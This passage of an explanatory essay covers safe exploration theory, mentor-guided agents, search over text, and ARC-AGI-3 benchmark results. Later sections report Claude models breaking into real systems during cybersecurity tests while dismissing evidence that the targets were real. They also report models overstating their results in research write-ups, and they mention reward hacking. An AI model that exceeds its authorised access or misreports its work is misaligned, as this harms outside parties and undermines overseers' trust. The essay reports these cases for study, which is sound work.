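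Two simpler methods, optimism and posterior sampling, avoid searching through future beliefs. An optimistic agent plans with the most favourable rules that fit the evidence. In posterior sampling, which Leike and colleagues studied as an alternative to AIXI, the agent draws one hypothesis from its belief and acts on it for a while. An optimistic robot would try the new glue at once, while a posterior-sampling robot would have a 20% chance of trying it on each repair. Neither method calculates the value of information, so both robots would behave this way even with γ = 0.5, when trying the new glue is worth 8 and using the usual glue is worth 10. In this example, the mistake wastes one repair.

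### Why the guarantees assume recovery

Guarantees for such methods usually limit regret, which is the total reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average loss per step shrinks to zero and early mistakes stop mattering, but this requires that the agent can recover from them. If an action has a 1% chance of ruin each time, an agent that tries it 100 times has about a 37% chance of surviving (0.99^100). After 500 tries, the chance is about 0.7%.

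Cutting a board is irreversible, but the robot can carry on working afterwards. A trap is a bad region of states with no way out, such as a burnt-down workshop. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without further information, no agent can guarantee a good result.

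Most theory excludes irreversible mistakes by assuming that every state can be reached from every other or that someone periodically resets the agent. Some work instead compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current state. By that standard, a robot that has burned down its workshop is performing optimally, since no policy could do better from there.

Learning to reverse mistakes helps only while reversal is possible. For example, a learned recovery policy can't help a robot whose motors are too weak to pull it out of a trap. *Learning to Undo* (2025) reports over 99% fewer catastrophic failures in two small environments, mainly because of an operation that rolls the agent back to an earlier state. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested this method and several others while making a trap harder to escape. All the methods that ran without resets, including those designed for safety,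 ended up in the trap more often, while ordinary learners with resets kept learning.

### Trying everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that the problem remains even under the standard that ignores past mistakes. If an agent is guaranteed to become optimal, from wherever it is, in every environment a computer could simulate, it must try every computable course of action infinitely often in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

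To see why, suppose an agent puts its gripper into the bandsaw five times and then never again. A second world is identical except that a sixth try brings maximum reward forever. The agent has the same experiences in both worlds, so it also stops after five tries in the second and misses the reward. It therefore isn't optimal in every world. The proof assumes that the true world doesn't offer near-maximum rewards forever, because an agent that had found those could safely stop looking.

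If each try has at least a probability ε > 0 of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only if it loses the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They prove a slightly weaker result for agents that become optimal only on average, including one that uses posterior sampling.

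The theorem doesn't establish how soon the agent is destroyed, so a robot might finish a ten-year working life first. But it does show that the guarantee itself is undesirable. As a child, one of the researchers wondered whether he could fly by jumping from a great enough height, and he sensibly didn't try it.

A Bayes-optimal agent, such as AIXI, lacks this guarantee and can stop exploring. It can also weigh the risk of ruin. Suppose the new glue has a 1% chance of destroying the workshop, an outcome worth −1,000, and its chance of merely failing falls to 79%. The trial is then worth about 45.6, so the robot keeps the usual glue. If the robot believes the chance of ruin is one in a million, the trial is worth almost 56 and it goes ahead. The robot's safety therefore depends on its belief about the chance of ruin, which it can't test without risking the workshop.

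### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor choose its actions. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero.

One experiment placed Mentee in a 10-by-10 grid with traps that, once entered, gave a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and three agents with optimality guarantees, and it deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. However, only Mentee's exploration is safe. When it acts on its own beliefs, it can still generalize wrongly and enter a trap.

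Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, also protect the agent when it acts for itself. Their agent ranks possible worlds by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy

$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal M_\beta}V_\nu^\pi(h)$$

where M_β is the set of worlds it kept and V is the expected return in world ν. This resembles pessimistic planning from recordings, but here the agent can ask for help. It tends to do so when the mentor's policy, in a world sampled from its belief, looks much better than its own worst case. Its performance also eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and it asks less and less often.

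The main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened, provided that a program can detect it within set limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here w(μ) is the initial probability of the true world μ. The proof uses a copy of μ in which all reward stops once E happens, and c_E is the probability of this copy relative to μ. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the two worlds. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps the copy in its set and avoids E, even if nobody has told it that E is bad.

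The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If w(μ) is 0.01 and c_E is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.9999999. Watching the mentor for a long time first can raise the probability the agent assigns to the true world, which lowers the required β. The guarantee holds only if the true world is among those the agent considers, and the calculation is intractable except for very simple sets of worlds.

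### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the belief over possible worlds with a measure of similarity between situations. In each round, the agent's payoff μ_t is its chance of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

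where x_t is the situation and y_t is the action. The product is the chance of getting through all T rounds. If 99 rounds are perfectly safe and one is certain to end in catastrophe, the average payoff is 0.99 but the product is zero. Regret here is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The agent never observes its payoffs and learns only by asking the mentor what to do.

They first proved that asking only occasional questions isn't enough in general. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, there are cases in which the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. For example, an agent might play a million rounds but ask only 100 questions, in an environment where the possible situations fall into 10,000 sections, each with its own safe action. The agent has to guess in at least 99% of sections, and its guesses are wrong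 about half the time. Even if each mistake carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about four in a million.

The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough for an agent to learn if mistakes were harmless. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm uses a standard learning method to propose an action, then looks for a similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If there is none, it asks for help. The learning method limits the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits the damage from each. As the number of rounds grows, both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help approach zero.

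The similarity check relies on an assumption called local generalization. If s and s′ are two situations and π^m is the mentor's policy, then

$$\bigl|\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))\bigr|\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

Using the mentor's action from state s′ in state s changes the risk by at most L times the distance between the two states. This bound fails if the robot measures similarity by appearance, since water and solvent look alike. The representation has to place states far apart when the difference between them is dangerous.

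### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent could meet the 2024 objective by safely doing nothing useful, if the mentor approved. The 2025 paper extends the result to earning reward in MDPs with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so reward lost by entering a trap counts against the agent even if it acts optimally afterward.

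The proof treats a departure from the mentor's effect on the next state as a kind of catastrophe. An algorithm that keeps the total of such departures close to zero visits nearly the same distribution of states as the mentor, and so earns nearly the same reward. Plaut and colleagues show that both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the growth is

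$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With n = 1, halving the rate of questions takes 16 times as many steps. With n = 10, it takes about four million times as many, so a robot in a complicated workshop would in practice keep asking.

The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, but the agent is then guaranteed only the mentor's level of performance. The agent must also see the full state, know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and measure distances between situations perfectly. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

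Without a mentor, an agent may still be able to decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can abstain for a reward of 0 or act for a reward of at most 1, with no lower limit on the reward. An algorithm that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. If every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to find out where acting would help.

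### Keeping a safe policy in reserve

A robot can also explore for itself if it has a safe policy to fall back on. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, describe SOOPER, which starts with a cautious policy learned from recordings or in a simulator. SOOPER also learns a world model that estimates its own uncertainty. Before each action, it calculates

$$\Phi=c_{<t}+\gamma^t Q_c(s_t,a_t)$$

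The first term is the discounted harm so far. The second is a pessimistic estimate of the harm from taking action a_t and then following the safe policy. If Φ reaches a set budget, SOOPER follows the safe policy instead. With a budget of 10 and 6 already used, it allows an action whose second term is 3.5 but not one whose second term is 4.5.

SOOPER plans optimistically inside its model, where it can try dangerous actions without doing harm. A simulated run ends wherever the safe policy would take over, with a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what that policy would earn. The planner therefore looks for routes that are better than the safe policy and stay within the budget. Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, SOOPER stays within the budget throughout learning, and they also proved a bound on its total regret. They tested it in simulation, where it did better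 than earlier methods, and on real hardware.

This is the most practical of these methods, but its guarantee covers expected discounted harm and doesn't rule out a catastrophe. It assumes that small changes in state or action have limited effects, that the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable, and that the safe policy really is safe. The robot also returns to a new starting state after each episode, which a workshop robot couldn't do after a fire.

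### A mentor with the same blind spot

Suppose the owner has thrown a few oily rags into the bin every week for years without a fire. A robot that learns from the owner may treat this as safe. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids causing unprecedented events, but binning oily rags is something the owner has done many times. Plaut and colleagues' agent would ask before binning thirty rags only if its similarity measure distinguished thirty rags from three. A safe policy learned from recordings of the owner could include the same habit.

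A mentor who understands fire risks would help, and so would a representation that includes heat and quantity, but both require someone to know which dangers matter. If nobody does, a mentor can still keep the robot close to habits that have worked so far, which is safer than trying everything.

### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

An agent that wrongly believes it is in a simulation has no reason for caution, because it thinks its actions can't do lasting harm. Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 for completing an exercise but causes harm worth −100 if the target is real. An agent that puts the chance of a real target at 0.5% expects a gain of 0.5 and acts. If it puts the chance at 5%, it expects a loss of 4 and does not act.

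In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic's first account, in July, covered three of the incidents and attributed them mainly to operational failures and to the models' belief that the targets were part of the simulation.

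The September assessment found that a false belief was only part of the explanation. It also describes biased reasoning, in which models dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task. Clearer evidence of a real environment barely changed Claude Mythos 5's actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when shown the same evidence piece by piece without the earlier context. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack.

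A third model checked whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but it carried on in most reruns from points in the same record. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

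## Language-model agents without stated rules or goals

The Claude models in those tests were working as language-model agents, which combine a language model with a harness, the software that gives the model memory, tools and a loop in which to act. The model reads a record of what has happened so far and writes its next action. The harness carries out the action and adds the result to the record. An action can be anything the model can write, so nobody has to supply a list of possible moves. But a program that searches through possible futures needs a way to divide text into moves and to score half-finished work, which text doesn't provide.

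### Tree search over text

DeepSeek tried MCTS while developing R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, but gave it up for two reasons. The first was that there were too many possible continuations to search. A chess position usually has a few dozen legal moves, but a language model picks each token from a vocabulary of around 100,000, so there are about 10^15 ways to write the next three tokens. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each node, but the model could then get stuck on solutions that were better only than similar ones. The second reason was the value model, which estimates how promising an unfinished solution is and so guides every step of the search. DeepSeek struggled to train an accurate enough one, and without it the model couldn't keep improving from its own searches as AlphaZero does.

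*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the simpler method that the company used instead. For each question, the model writes 16 complete answers and a program checks them. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here r_i is the reward for answer i. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the advantage is +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. DeepSeek trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, and its average accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

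With this method, the model learns little from very hard questions. If it has a 1% chance of answering correctly, all 16 answers are wrong 85% of the time. They then get the same reward, so training doesn't favor any of them.

*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) brought tree search back for questions of this kind. The root of the tree is the question, and each node adds a step of reasoning instead of a single token. A branch ends when it reaches a final answer or the maximum depth. A checker gives it +1 if the answer is correct and −1 otherwise, and the program passes this score back along the branch, giving more of it to later steps. In a correct solution with four steps, for example, the steps gain 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If every branch is wrong, the program uses the solution that the model was most confident about as a negative example.

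The program chooses where to search next by comparing all the unexpanded nodes in the tree, whereas AlphaZero walks down from the root each time. It prefers deeper nodes and those whose parents have scored well, and it accounts for the model's uncertainty. To save computing time, Wu and colleagues searched only on problems that the model rarely solved, and stored the correct solutions they found. Their small, 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 62.95% on a set of mathematics benchmarks, a record for its size. Training it this way used 5.7 times fewer GPU hours than simply training for longer.

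DeepSearch reduces the first of DeepSeek's problems by branching on whole steps, and it avoids the second by scoring steps from checked answers instead of a trained value model. It therefore works only where a program can check the answer. Its scoring rule also suits mathematics in particular. Once a step has been part of a correct solution, later failures that pass through it don't lower its score. This makes sense for a derivation, where one valid route to the answer is enough. But a workshop robot that scored plans this way would keep giving a good score to a glue that had held once and then failed nine times.

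### Agents with a simulator to consult

In MCTS, a fixed program decides what to simulate, how to combine the results and when to stop. A language-model agent could make these decisions itself if it had a simulator as a tool. It could try an action in the simulator, read the predicted result, and then decide whether to take that action in the actual environment.

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that process both text and images. The agents had to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole, walk to a target in a simulated home, move objects with a robot arm, and push boxes in Sokoban. An exact copy of the environment served as a simulator, so its predictions were always right. Agents didn't know about the simulator in one condition, could use it whenever they liked in another, and had to simulate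 each action before taking it in a third. The table shows how often agents used the optional simulator at least once, and their average success rates.

| Model | Used the simulator (%) | Success without it (%) | Success with it available (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 27 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 40 | 36 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61 | 41 | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 47 | 48 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | over 99 | 35 | 27 |
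| Llama-4-Scout | 66 | 42 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7 | 20 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53 | 40 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22 | 37 | 33 |

Six of the nine models did worse with a perfect simulator available, and only the two GPT-5 models improved, slightly. Forcing agents to use it lowered average success further on every task. Qian and colleagues also had the models answer questions about images, with a video generator as the simulator. Access to the generator made almost no difference, and GPT-5 never used it.

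The researchers sorted the failures with the help of GPT-4o. Agents often kept replanning without making progress, misread what the simulation showed, or lost track of the task. Many used the simulator to confirm a single guess instead of comparing alternatives. If the guess was wrong, a plausible simulation could make the agent more confident in it. Qian and colleagues suggest that agents should propose several possibilities, simulate each, and choose the one that fits best, which is much closer to what a search program does.

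The test's design may explain some of the losses when simulation was compulsory. As the researchers describe the procedure, simulated and real actions count towards the same step limit, so an agent that simulates every action before taking it would have only half as many real actions. Agents that used the simulator more often also failed more often, but the extra calls may not have caused the failures, since an agent is likely to make more calls when a task is difficult.

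GPT-5 did improve, from 77% to 89% success on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban. The study didn't test Claude or Gemini models, and all the models it did test are now well behind the best. It is good evidence that an accurate world model isn't enough if the agent hasn't learned to plan with it, but it doesn't show how well current agents would do.

### Puzzles without instructions

The agents in that study knew what they were supposed to achieve. In ARC-AGI-3, the set of games in which OPINE-World looked for missing variables, agents are told neither the rules nor the goal. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, select a cell, or undo its last action. Nothing moves until it acts. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and each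 is meant to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set.

Each game has several levels, which get harder and combine what the player learned earlier. The first level is easy enough that random actions sometimes complete it. The agent has to find out what its actions do, work out what completes a level, and plan how to get there. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only the games that at least two of the ten finished. The foundation's statement that people can solve all the games therefore means that, for each game, some people can solve it.

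The score for a level compares the agent's number of actions with a person's:

$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here a is the number of actions the agent took, and h is the number taken by a fairly good human player, such as the third best of five who completed the level. If h is 10, an agent that takes 20 actions scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Without the square, these scores would be 50% and 10%. An agent that takes fewer than h actions gets a small bonus, up to a cap. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking does not lower the score.

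Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the fifth for 5/15. Suppose an agent matches the human action count on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never completes the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or 47%.

The foundation stops an agent that has used five times the typical human number of actions on a level. By then the agent could earn only about 4% for the level, so the limit hardly changes the averages. But with this limit, a score near zero can come from an agent that never understood the game or from one that was merely slow.

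### From below 1% to 100%

When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the four leading models it tested scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Scores then rose quickly. The table gives results on the foundation's hidden games. The foundation's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and summarises the record when it gets too long.

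| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures the foundation released on December 4. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. According to ARC Prize, it wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan moves. So it built a compact world model in text while it played, without being given a separate simulator.

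The two columns differ so much because of memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains this using GPT-5.6 Sol as an example. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its earlier moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used a summary instead of deleting the oldest part. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

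An agent that doesn't know the rules acts on a belief that depends on its whole history. It loses part of that belief if its harness discards the history or the conclusions drawn from it. Removing AssistanceZero's memory did similar damage.

More reasoning per turn can partly make up for poor memory. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. The whole test also cost less at maximum effort, about $26,000 compared with $48,000, because the model needed fewer actions. With the provider adapter, the model scored 98.4% and 98.6% at the same settings, so the additional reasoning made little difference.

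### How much of the score belongs to the model

The harness explains only part of GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result, though Constantin (2026) credits it with the result in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. With the same two kinds of help, retained reasoning and summaries, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3% on easier games, while Astra reached 99.9% on harder ones. The better memory raised Astra's score by 37 points, but it doesn't solve the games on its own.

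The kind of help a harness gives also matters. Early in the benchmark's development, the foundation paid researchers to build harnesses after seeing three of the public games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. Its designers had evidently built in a strategy that suited some games and not others. Keeping a model's own reasoning adds no such strategy, and a workshop robot would presumably have this kind of memory too, so the adapter scores are more relevant for judging what an agent can do in practice. The standard scores are better for comparing models under equal conditions, although The Decoder notes a dispute over whether the conditions were equal. The official test may have used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had.

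The rise may also come from training on similar puzzles, which Anthropic could have done without seeing the hidden ones. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that the company developed Claude Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public. Guanghan Ning tested the model on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games, where it improved on its predecessor far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way.

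That pattern fits training on puzzle games in general, as Ning says, but Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. The foundation tried to limit the problem by making the hidden games unlike the public ones. Even so, a model that has practised on thousands of invented puzzles may have learned which goals puzzle designers tend to choose, a skill that would help less in a workshop.

Specially built systems also did well in the foundation's separate competition, which uses another set of hidden games. The winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% with an open-source system that runs without internet access. Faisal also describes the winning entry in the paper competition. Alexis Fox and colleagues gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done and let it search that record with code. This is further evidence that reliable access to past observations and actions is a large part of solving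 these games.

### Finding a goal that someone has fixed

Results on ARC-AGI-3 are the best evidence so far that an agent can work out both the rules and the goal of an unfamiliar environment. In March 2026 it was reasonable to doubt that language models could do this. By December, models from three companies had scored between 50% and 81% without the extra memory. These scores are no longer below that of the average human tester, which OpenAI estimates would be 48% on the public games.

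However, finding the goal of a game is easier than finding out what a person wants. The foundation's instructions to the model begin: "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The agent therefore knows that each level has a definite goal, and only has to discover which arrangement of the grid counts as winning. The next level appears when it guesses correctly, so an agent with three guesses about the goal can try each in turn and soon know which is right.

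The workshop robot gets no such signal. If it locks up the chisels and the owner says nothing, the robot may have guessed correctly, or the owner may not have looked in the cupboard yet. The owner may also not have decided what "tidy" means for a half-finished chair, whereas a game's designer sets the winning condition before the agent starts playing.

Agents can also recover from mistakes in these games. Some games let the agent undo its last action, and after losing, it can restart and use what it has learned. *ARC-AGI-3* lists risk among the resources that an intelligent agent should use sparingly, but the score measures all of them by the number of actions, so an agent can sometimes score higher by gambling. Suppose a person needs 10 actions for a level, and an agent has two equally likely guesses about the goal. A careful agent uses 5 actions to find out which is right and then 10 to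 complete the level, for a score of (10/15)², or 44%. A bolder agent picks a guess at random. Half the time it finishes in 10 actions and scores 100%, and the other half it has to start again, takes 20 actions in total and scores 25%, for an average of 62.5%.

Checking would be worth the five actions if the wrong guess burned down the workshop. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore shows that an agent learns quickly from mistakes, but gives little evidence of whether it would avoid a mistake it couldn't recover from.

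### When a computer can check the answer

The games reward a correct solution immediately, while a proof checker in mathematics also tests every step. In November 2026, Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that allows such checking. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as the newsletter *AI #196* reports.

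When Claude optimises a proof for length, Lean checks each version with perfect reliability and rejects any that is missing a necessary line. A search can therefore try a huge number of cuts without the risk of accepting one that only looks right. Someone still has to check that the formal statement is the one mathematicians care about, but it is very short compared with the proof, and people can read it.

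AI has had much less success with research questions that no program can settle. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method for training AI that would be as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose human answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had studied the questions rejected both results.

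| Task | What decides whether it succeeded | When the verdict comes | What a failed attempt uses up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof checker | At once, for every step | Computing time |
| ARC-AGI-3 | The game | When a level ends | Some actions |
| AI research | Experiments and expert judgement | After long experiments | Money and time |
| Looking after a workshop | The owner, who may not notice | After days or years, or never | Sometimes the workshop |

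Differences in how reliably answers can be checked could explain this contrast in two ways. A reliable checker lets an agent discard every failed attempt while it works. It also helps during training. DeepSeek used fixed rules to reward answers in mathematics and programming because it had observed that models learn to exploit reward models, the neural networks that judge answers. For general questions it did use reward models, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. If other companies face the same limit, models will have had far more useful training on problems with checkable answers.

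An agent that has learned to seek reward might also write a report to impress its reader, which would fit the overstated write-ups. But neither result establishes that this was the cause, and people overstate their results too.

### Other reasons for the gap

Checkability can't be the whole explanation, because the models in Epoch AI's task could run experiments to measure how much their method improved training. But each measurement took time and money, so they could make far fewer attempts than a program that checks proofs would allow. If a planner can get only a few dozen accurate measurements, its situation may be closer to relying on expert judgement than to checking proofs in Lean.

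Training data may matter as much as feedback. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and the field provides exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Mathematics has a long published record, whereas a newly invented training method isn't in any model's training data. Two newer models with prior knowledge of the method did better on Epoch AI's task but still didn't fully solve it, so missing knowledge was only part of the difficulty.

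Task length alone is a weaker explanation, since a 76,000-line proof is also very long. But length does more harm when errors go unnoticed, because later steps build on them. A checker lets the agent find and fix each mistake before going on. Lean can also check the smaller results within a long proof separately, whereas a research project may depend on an early choice of question that nobody can judge until the end.

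Physical tasks add difficulties unrelated to goals or feedback. On Qian and colleagues' robot arm task, GPT-5 succeeded in 19% of attempts and the older GPT-4o in 51%. Giving GPT-5 a perfect simulator raised its success to only 20%. The agent had to specify where to pick up and put down each object, so it could fail by choosing the wrong sequence of actions or by choosing the right sequence but misreading a position from the image. The success rate doesn't distinguish these failures, but one could give the agent the exact position of every object and see how many failures remain. The distinction matters for the workshop because a better gripper or better vision could keep a robot from dropping a can of solvent, but the robot would need a better plan to avoid putting the can next to the heater.

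The comparison between mathematics and research is also biased. People hear much more about the conjectures AI has proved than about those it spent weeks on without success. Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues chose their tasks in advance, one training method and two research questions, and reported what happened. If someone had picked a few famous conjectures at random and given an AI the same budget, the record in mathematics might look less impressive. A fairer test of how much checking matters would give agents the same research question twice, once with a quick and reliable measure of progress and once with only an expert verdict at the end.
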